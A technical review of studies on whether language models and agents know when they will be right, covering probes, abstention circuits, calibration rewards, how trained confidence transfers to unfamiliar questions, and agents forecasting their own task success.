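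The first comparison cannot show whether one of the models has extra information. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model. Comparing AUROCs would avoid this problem.

Xiao and colleagues got a stronger result by training Qwen3 8B to predict whether answers from eight models, including its own, were correct. They compared this general predictor with versions of Qwen3 8B that were each trained on one model's answers. The general predictor was 2.2 points more accurate on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It even predicted Qwen3 8B's own correctness better than the version trained only on Qwen3 8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

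Much of this advantage comes from knowledge of the subject matter. When the predictors saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the models' names lowered the general predictor's accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the 74.5% of a predictor trained on one model. But the general predictor had also seen eight times as many marked answers as each single-model predictor. The experiment therefore shows that other models' records are very useful, but it doesn't rule out a weak private signal in the single-model predictor.

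Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such a signal in models' activations by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own activations at the end of the question, and others used those of different models given the same question. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

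On the full question sets, the models' own activations gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that an advantage was hidden because the models often succeeded or failed on the same questions. If two models both succeed or both fail on 800 of 1,000 questions, a probe that perfectly predicted the second model's results would also be right about the first model 80% of the time, without any information about the first. The actual agreement rates were about 80% on factual questions and 75% on maths.

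The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did in all nine combinations of model and question set. On maths questions, they gave no advantage. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. These results fit the idea that models can differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on the model.

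The private signal is very weak, though. In a later analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe on Gemma's own activations had an AUROC 0.034 higher than the best outside probe on the TriviaQA disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues report this as 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe and a perfect score. The outside probe's AUROC must therefore have been about $1-0.034/0.068=0.50$, and Gemma's own probe's about 0.53. The same calculation gives about 0.50 for Llama's own probe, which is chance.

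The design may also exaggerate the advantage. The two models had opposite results on these questions, so if an outside probe partly tracks the successes of the model it reads, it will be pushed toward wrong predictions. A gap still implies that at least one model's activations contain information specific to that model, but part of the gap may come from the other model rather than the one being predicted. The evidence is also only correlational, since the team did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

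### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

A model may get a private signal about what it knows from a mechanism that recognises familiar names. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a pathway in one of the company's Claude models that, by default, makes the model reply that it cannot answer. Recognising a familiar name suppresses this pathway. Lindsey notes that the recognition mechanism appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the name. A model may therefore recognise a scientist's name and answer a question about where the scientist was born, even though it never learned the birthplace. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that link failures of this kind to false answers.

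*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. If a model has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago, it may say he was born there. This error comes from a strong learned association, so the computation behind it may look much like the recall of a fact.

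The team gave 12,293 prompts about facts from Wikidata, a public database, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table shows how well different signals separated Llama's right answers from each kind of error.

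| AUROC for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia page views were nearly as good as the probes at identifying unassociated errors, even though they contain no information about the model. This suggests that a probe trained on trivia may partly measure how famous its subjects are. An outside observer could therefore predict many of these errors without access to the model's activations.

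Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, which users are probably more likely to ask about. The team trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from right answers.

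Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, since the team selected them for depending heavily on the subject's name. But the two also responded alike when the team corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, a test it had not used to sort the errors. This is causal evidence that the two rely on similar steps. It doesn't rule out that activations contain some information about truth, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance.

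Cheang and colleagues' account is compatible with the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found. A model's activations could show whether it has a strong memory to draw on, which an outsider cannot easily know, without showing whether that memory is correct.

### From an internal signal to a decision

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens between the signal and the reply. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the team compared the highest score of any token that would begin an answer with the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention:

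$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\text{answer}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\text{abstain}}z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score the model gives token $t$ before converting the scores to probabilities. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, so the models had useful information that did not always lead them to abstain.

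To find the parts of the network responsible, the team gave each component a gate that could turn its output up or down. They tuned the gates to separate the two kinds of question, then pushed them all toward open in one run and toward closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, a median of 5.2% of each network. Components that promoted answering tended to come earlier, while those that promoted abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

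Moderately amplifying the components that promoted abstention cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. This mostly raises the threshold for answering, without making the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the components that promoted answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components. This suggests that these components carry much of the information that distinguishes the questions, in addition to pushing the model to answer.

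A small classifier trained on the circuit's outputs chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. It also reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from marked questions, but its success still shows that the circuit's components contained information that was partly lost in the final margin.

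These experiments cover only unanswerable questions, not answerable ones that the model gets wrong. Recognising that a passage lacks the necessary information requires understanding the passage, which an outside observer could do just as well.

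## Does trained self-knowledge hold on unfamiliar questions?

Many of the most accurate confidence estimates so far came from probes and models trained on marked answers. A developer usually has marked answers for only some of the questions users will ask, so the training has to carry over to the rest.

Developers can leave the model as it is and train a probe on its activations. A probe costs very little to run, and Yang and colleagues consider it a good compromise between cost and quality. Developers can also fine-tune the model, or a copy of it, on a record of its right and wrong answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). Or they can have the model state a probability with each answer and base part of its reward on how close that probability came to the outcome. (A model may also adjust its confidence after failing earlier in the same conversation, but that does not change its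 weights.)

### A reward that favours the true probability

Developers of reasoning models usually reward a right answer with one point and a wrong one with nothing, so a wild guess costs the model nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. If a model states confidence $q$ in an answer, and $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

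$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The model then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q=p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average score is 0.36 for a stated probability of 60%, 0.27 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%. The remaining $p^2$ grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

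The point for a right answer is necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, but it would lose 0.24 on average by trying a question it had a 60% chance of getting right. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even with the point included. At $p=0.6$ the expected reward is $0.6-0.673=-0.073$, which is less than the zero a model gets for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

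The formula gives the best number to state, but the model still has to estimate $p$ from its activations and reasoning. It can learn which cues predict success on the training questions, but the reward gives it no incentive to prefer cues that also work on other questions.

### What a model learns from its own record

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated which cues models learn to use. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), arithmetic problems and medical questions. The first two sets each had a four-option and a ten-option version, and the medical questions had four options. The models answered without written reasoning, so the probability a model gave to the right option was its expected accuracy on that question.

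The team split each set by topic and used about 90% of the questions for training. In medicine, for example, questions about ophthalmology, physiology and skin appeared only in the test. The team added a LoRA adapter and a last-layer probe to each model and trained them to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. The adapted copy could no longer answer questions, so it served only as a predictor.

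Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, with improvement in every model and every set. Some of the improvement may come from replacing a stated percentage with a probe. The team also gave assistants plain text without their usual chat format, which put the untrained models at a disadvantage.

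A predictor could reach 0.73 without recognising errors at all. Yax and colleagues therefore also compared its predictions with output consistency, which they defined as

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets the same.

Take a question with four options on which a model picks the same wrong answer 95% of the time and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three. Its accuracy is $0.05/3$, or 1.7%. The entropy is

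$$H=-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{3}=0.253,$$

so the consistency is $1-0.253/1.386=0.82$. If the favoured answer were right, the accuracy would be 95% and the consistency would still be 0.82.

| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right answer | 95% | 0.82 |
| 95% on one wrong answer | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| 25% on each | 25% | 0 |

A predictor that relies on the consistency of the model's answers gives the first two questions the same confidence. It can still do well on average, because when a competent model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is usually right.

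The predictions tracked accuracy on held-out topics close to the training questions, but they tracked consistency on more distant ones. Qwen3.5-9B showed this difference in a single training run on each subject.

| Correlation of Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence with | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model's trained confidence was high on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing right, although its accuracy often did. Across all ten models, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

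Arithmetic was probably different because the test problems were very similar to problems the predictor had already seen. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included multiplication by larger numbers as well as addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when the team tested them on medicine and MMLU-Pro. The subject itself does not explain the result, because models trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro followed consistency on everything, including arithmetic.

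The researchers also used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training questions, the closer the prediction came to consistency relative to accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

The predictors tracked consistency early in training and accuracy later. For medicine and MMLU-Pro, the later improvement applied only to the training questions, which suggests the predictors were memorising which questions the model had got wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who learns a model's strengths from its record. They see consistency as the more personal signal because it reflects how settled the model's own answer is.

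Since the probe read the last layer, it might have been picking up the option probabilities the model was about to produce. The team repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still followed consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro. On arithmetic, they no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency. The middle layers therefore already contain information about how consistent the model's answers will be.

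If these results hold more widely, training on marked answers does not give a model a general ability to notice its confident mistakes. Yax and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be undetectable from the inside, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments don't establish that, and Cheang and colleagues' probe did somewhat better than chance at separating right answers from errors based on strong associations. Yax and colleagues also compressed their models to four bits per parameter and did not let them reason in writing. A larger model that works through a question may find a contradiction that shows its first answer was wrong.

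### Training on one subject and testing on another

Correlations can't show whether a predictor's percentages are too high or too low. Damani and colleagues measured both calibration and discrimination after training Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They mixed the relevant paragraphs with irrelevant ones and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

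| | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Rewarded with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the Brier penalty ranked its answers almost as well on the new sets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested P(IK) on new tasks. A developer could undo much of the rise in ECE by using some graded answers from the new subject.

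The probe's ECE rose even more, from 0.10 to 0.38, but this is only partly a failure of transfer, because the probe was already poor on HotpotQA. Its Brier score there was 0.24, slightly worse than the $0.63\times0.37=0.233$ it would have scored by always stating the model's accuracy of 63%. It had learned roughly how often the model was right, but very little about which answers were right. The model's success rates were different on the new sets, so even the rate the probe had learned was of little use on them.

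The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not always carry over to unfamiliar questions. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths and tested on five other sets, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned classifier, from 0.65 to 0.53 for a probe, and from 0.67 to 0.60 for the model trained with the Brier penalty. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions failed on maths.

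Damani and colleagues also had their model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. Omitting the analysis raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on the datasets other than HotpotQA from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding it to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered that model's ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the written analysis.

Finlay and colleagues trained a model on maths questions to give one estimate before it reasons and another after it answers. They then tested it on three kinds of question outside that training. The table covers the later estimate.

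| | 7B: Accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: Accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (science) | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The larger model improved most at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Before the calibration training, which included no trivia, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.597, while the smaller model's was already 0.763. The smaller model's AUROC on GPQA barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. A signal available on any subject, such as output consistency, could explain the larger model's gain, but Finlay and colleagues did not measure consistency.

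Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA. They had trained on a subject where they were right about 80% of the time, and they did not lower their confidence nearly enough on SimpleQA's questions, which they almost always got wrong. Always stating 5% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger. The training still helped, since models rewarded only for right answers were more poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.789 and 0.942.

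Confidence estimates made before reasoning transferred worst. On the three new sets, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to give only this kind of estimate had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.61, and the larger model had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57.

Finlay and colleagues tried swapping the targets of their two estimates, training the early one on the single answer and the later one on the success rate over several attempts. The smaller model's ECE on maths hardly changed (0.024 instead of 0.028). On the three new sets, the swap raised both models' ECE every time, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. The warm-up training also differed, so the targets may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who tested the smaller model only on maths would have missed the problem.

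Calibration training can also reduce accuracy on unfamiliar questions without reducing it on familiar ones. Damani and colleagues first gave one maths model 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. It had the lowest ECE on the other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained without the examples. Finlay and colleagues applied a simplified version of Damani and colleagues' reward to their larger model. Its maths accuracy stayed within a percentage point of that of a model rewarded only for right answers, but it got 42.8% right on GPQA, compared with 59.9% for the other model.

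### Language and local knowledge

A question can also be unfamiliar because of its language. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 trivia, maths and logic questions in English and in Marathi translation, and had them state their confidence before and after answering. Marathi is spoken mainly in western India. Native speakers also wrote 201 questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had covered before the models' training ended. Kale did not train the models' confidence, so the results show how well the confidence commercial models already state carries over to unfamiliar questions.

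| ECE on factual questions | English | Translated into Marathi | Local Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation had little effect on GPT-5.4 and a somewhat larger effect on Claude. It never changed the ECE by more than 0.04 on the maths and logic questions. The local questions had a much larger effect, which fits the idea that a model's confidence depends more on what its training data contains about a subject than on the language of the question.

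But the comparison has a serious weakness, because Kale doesn't report how many of the local questions the models got right. If those questions were harder than the trivia questions, the hard-easy effect could raise the ECE without any new failure of self-assessment. The two sets were also written and marked differently, and Kale accepts that locality alone may not explain the gap.

The AUROCs are less alarming. Before answering, GPT-5.4 could barely tell which questions it would get right even on English trivia, where its AUROC was 0.567. Its AUROC fell to 0.521 on local questions, a drop smaller than the margin of error on the English figure. Claude's fell further, from 0.656 to 0.558.

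### Events after training

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions about sport, politics, business and other subjects. The questions came from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events, and the resulting benchmark is called KalshiBench. All the outcomes became known in October and November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered them from training.

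The published calibration errors are unreliable because the prompt required the model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". A model that followed this instruction would give a number below 50% nearly every time it answered "no".

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 191 | 177 |
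| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 204 | 42 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so its numbers were almost certainly its confidence in its own answers. Nel scored them as probabilities of "yes", so a correct "no" with 95% confidence counted as a severe error. Claude mostly followed the instruction to give the probability of "yes", which probably explains much of its lead in ECE (0.120 against GPT-5.2's 0.395). Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning worsens calibration rests largely on that comparison.

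The average confidences are safer to use, because they appear to treat a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". By that measure, all five models were overconfident, from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 points for Qwen. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which forecasts would be wrong. Each model's average confidence in its wrong forecasts was only 1 to 5 points below its overall average, and forecasts made with more than 90% confidence were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. The models' forecasts were not much more accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right 60% of the time.

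This shows that overconfidence persists after the cutoff, but not that the cutoff makes it worse. Testing this would require comparing the results with those for similar questions about earlier events. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident by an average of 9 points on ordinary questions whose answers were already known, which is within the range Nel found.

### Gaps in the tests

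These experiments trained confidence on outcomes but tested it only on new topics and subjects. Kale and Nel covered translation, local knowledge and later events, but they used confidence that the models stated on request. Neither trained a predictor in English and tested it in Marathi, or trained one on old events and tested it on new ones.

Researchers have only partly tested whether trained self-knowledge holds when information is missing. Damani and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA questions in both training and testing, so their model could learn what a question with missing evidence looks like. A stricter test would train the model only on questions with all the evidence, then test it on questions with some of the evidence removed. The P(IK) experiments came closest to this, since their predictors responded to added articles and hints even though their training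 questions had none.

Developers also replace their models often, and a predictor trained on one version's mistakes could become outdated when the next version makes different ones. None of these teams tested a predictor on an updated model. They tested only single questions, but an agent's success can depend on dozens of steps and on files it has not yet opened.

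## Can agents predict whether they will complete a task?

An agent's task differs from a single question because success depends on many steps. Suppose a job takes 30 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $q$, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success})=q^{30}.$$

If an agent must complete 30 steps, gets each one right with independent probability $q$, and cannot recover from mistakes, its chance of finishing the task is $q^{30}$. This is 55% for $q=0.98$ and 74% for $q=0.99$, so an agent that believes its reliability at each step is 99% when it is really 98% overestimates its chance of finishing by 19 percentage points. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, for example by reading an error message and trying another command, so the formula underestimates their chance of finishing. This doesn't make forecasting easier, because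 the agent must also estimate how well it will recover.

Evidence also arrives during the work. An agent fixing a bug may find the faulty line early, or run a test and see it fail, and it can revise its estimate each time. If its estimate $p_t$ is calibrated at every stage $t$, then across many tasks

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=\text{success rate}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

An agent that completes 40% of its tasks should have an average confidence of 40% at the start, in the middle and at the end. Its estimates should rise on the tasks it will complete and fall on the others. If the average drifts up or down, the estimates were miscalibrated at some stage. If the estimates change in the same way on both groups of tasks, the agent has learned little about which tasks are going wrong.

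### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection, each small enough to solve in one reply. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models a task, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely they were to get it right in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models then wrote the code in a separate conversation. The reasoning models had their reasoning switched off. Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't.

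Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on larger jobs, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires changes to a real software project, and the average solution covers 107 lines in about four files. Before the agent started, a separate copy of the same model read the task and the project's code and estimated the agent's chance of success. The estimates averaged about 70% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 35% of the tasks; 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 27%; and 99% for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22%. Gemini's estimates were so close to 100% that they barely varied from task to task.

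Newer models show the same bias. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two models with 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to forecast its success at tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a system or repairing a repository. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its capability than one attempt would.

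| | Success, easier set | Forecast, easier set | Success, harder set | Forecast, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set (Terminal-Bench 2.1), though by slightly less than their success rates fell. Some forecasts for individual tasks were much further off than the averages. On a task about authentication over a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

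On the easier set, the small models' Brier scores were 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50%. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, no better than if it had always stated its success rate of 72.8%, which would have given a score of at most $0.728\times0.272=0.198$.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. On average, the model forecast a 61.7% chance of solving each one, but it solved nine (10.3%).

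Some of that gap comes from how the list was made. A model that picks the problems to which it gives the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, so its overconfidence would probably be smaller on problems that someone else chose. On the other hand, the model was originally asked for problems it could resolve in one or two focused sessions, and copies of it then worked on them for almost three weeks.

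The forecasts still ranked the problems somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on the same argument.

### While the work goes on

Barkan and colleagues ran their step-by-step experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects, of which they could run 499. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or Python code. After each call, it estimated its chance of resolving the problem with its remaining calls, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success at the task.

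The team expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. But all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure after submitting than after their first tool call. GPT-5.1 with reasoning on did not improve significantly, and the reasoning models as a group did no better than the rest.

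The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence climbed quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly climbed on the tasks they went on to fail. However, the late figures include agents that had already finished. If an agent submitted after 20 calls, the team carried its last estimate forward to step 70, while agents still working kept revising theirs. Several Sonnet models again distinguished successes from failures much better when they reflected on the result after submitting.

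Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read the agent's record when the run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The table also includes estimates made before and after the run.

| Average confidence | Tasks solved | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
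| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, a pattern the paper calls "cold feet". The fall brought GPT's and Gemini's average confidence closer to their actual success rates and took Claude's below its own. But confidence fell on both successful and failed runs, and the two averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks its agent solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini may be a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the other two, but its agent solved only 22 tasks.

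### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

| | SWE-bench Verified experiment | SWE-bench Pro experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The agent doing the work | A separate copy that reads the record |
| When | After every tool call and after submission | At three points during the run |
| Instructions | Estimate accurately, given progress so far | Check whether the approach is sound and look for signs of confusion |
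| Tasks | 499 | 100, with low success rates |
| Models | Ten from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Any of these differences could matter, and neither team varied them one at a time. The working agent's earlier steps appear in the conversation as its own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The observer saw the same kind of record presented as someone else's work, and its prompt told it to look for problems.

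The timing of the estimate probably matters too. The observer made its last check with a quarter of the run left, when the agent might not have fixed the problem yet. Another copy of the model, which saw the finished patch but had not followed the work, was more confident on average, by 10 points for Gemini, 26 for GPT and 44 for Claude. Both copies judged the same tasks, so their average confidence would have been the same if they were calibrated. The models seem to have treated unfinished work as a bad sign and a complete patch as a good one, even though most of the patches failed.

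*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps to test the first explanation. Five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, answered difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. As in the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the working agent stated its confidence at every step. Its final confidence was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. The agents got between a third and a half of the questions right, so these changes largely cancel out in the overall average. Confidence therefore doesn't always rise on failing tasks when the working agent is asked.

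How easily an agent can recognise its own failure may matter more. An agent looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador can check each candidate against the question, but a coding agent's patch may look right and still fail tests that the agent cannot see. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excluded ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and WebShop (simulated online shopping) from its main comparison because failure there was so easy to recognise that the models' simple ratings of their own runs already worked about as well as they could.

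The two coding experiments conflict on the direction of the average, but in both, most models were overconfident at most stages, and watching the work proceed did not reliably help them identify which tasks would fail. These shared findings matter more than the conflict to anyone supervising an agent.

### How early a warning can come

Even on the research questions, stated confidence predicted the outcome well only at the end of a run. Averaged over the five models and three sets of questions, its AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at the 90% point, and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on token probabilities did worse throughout. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and combining several measures did not help.

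Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In the headmaster example, the agent changed direction twice during its first four searches, and its confidence dropped from 70% to 55%. The fourth search led it to the right person, and its confidence ended at 95%. Its early estimates were about lines of search it later abandoned. The team detected switches from phrases such as "let me try a different approach", and found them in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the main English set of web-search questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 by five steps after it.

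This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The last switch can be identified only in hindsight, and the steps after it come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence anyway. The late jump in AUROC appeared on all three sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, where the detector found a switch in only 37% of runs. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed about a quarter of the switches in a hand-checked sample.

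Confidence scores can also seem to give good early warning of failure while depending little on how the current attempt is going. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that confidence can rank steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how far the run has progressed. For example, in games where failed runs last longer than successful ones, late steps mostly come from failures, so confidence that just declines with time will get a good AUROC.

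The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of text adventure games called TextWorld. Before training, the confidence it stated at each step was close to chance at predicting whether the run would succeed. Hathidara then trained the model on recorded runs, with a Brier-style reward for confidence that matched the outcome.

| AUROC over all steps | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
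|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| After training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and length of output only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| After training, with those two factors removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

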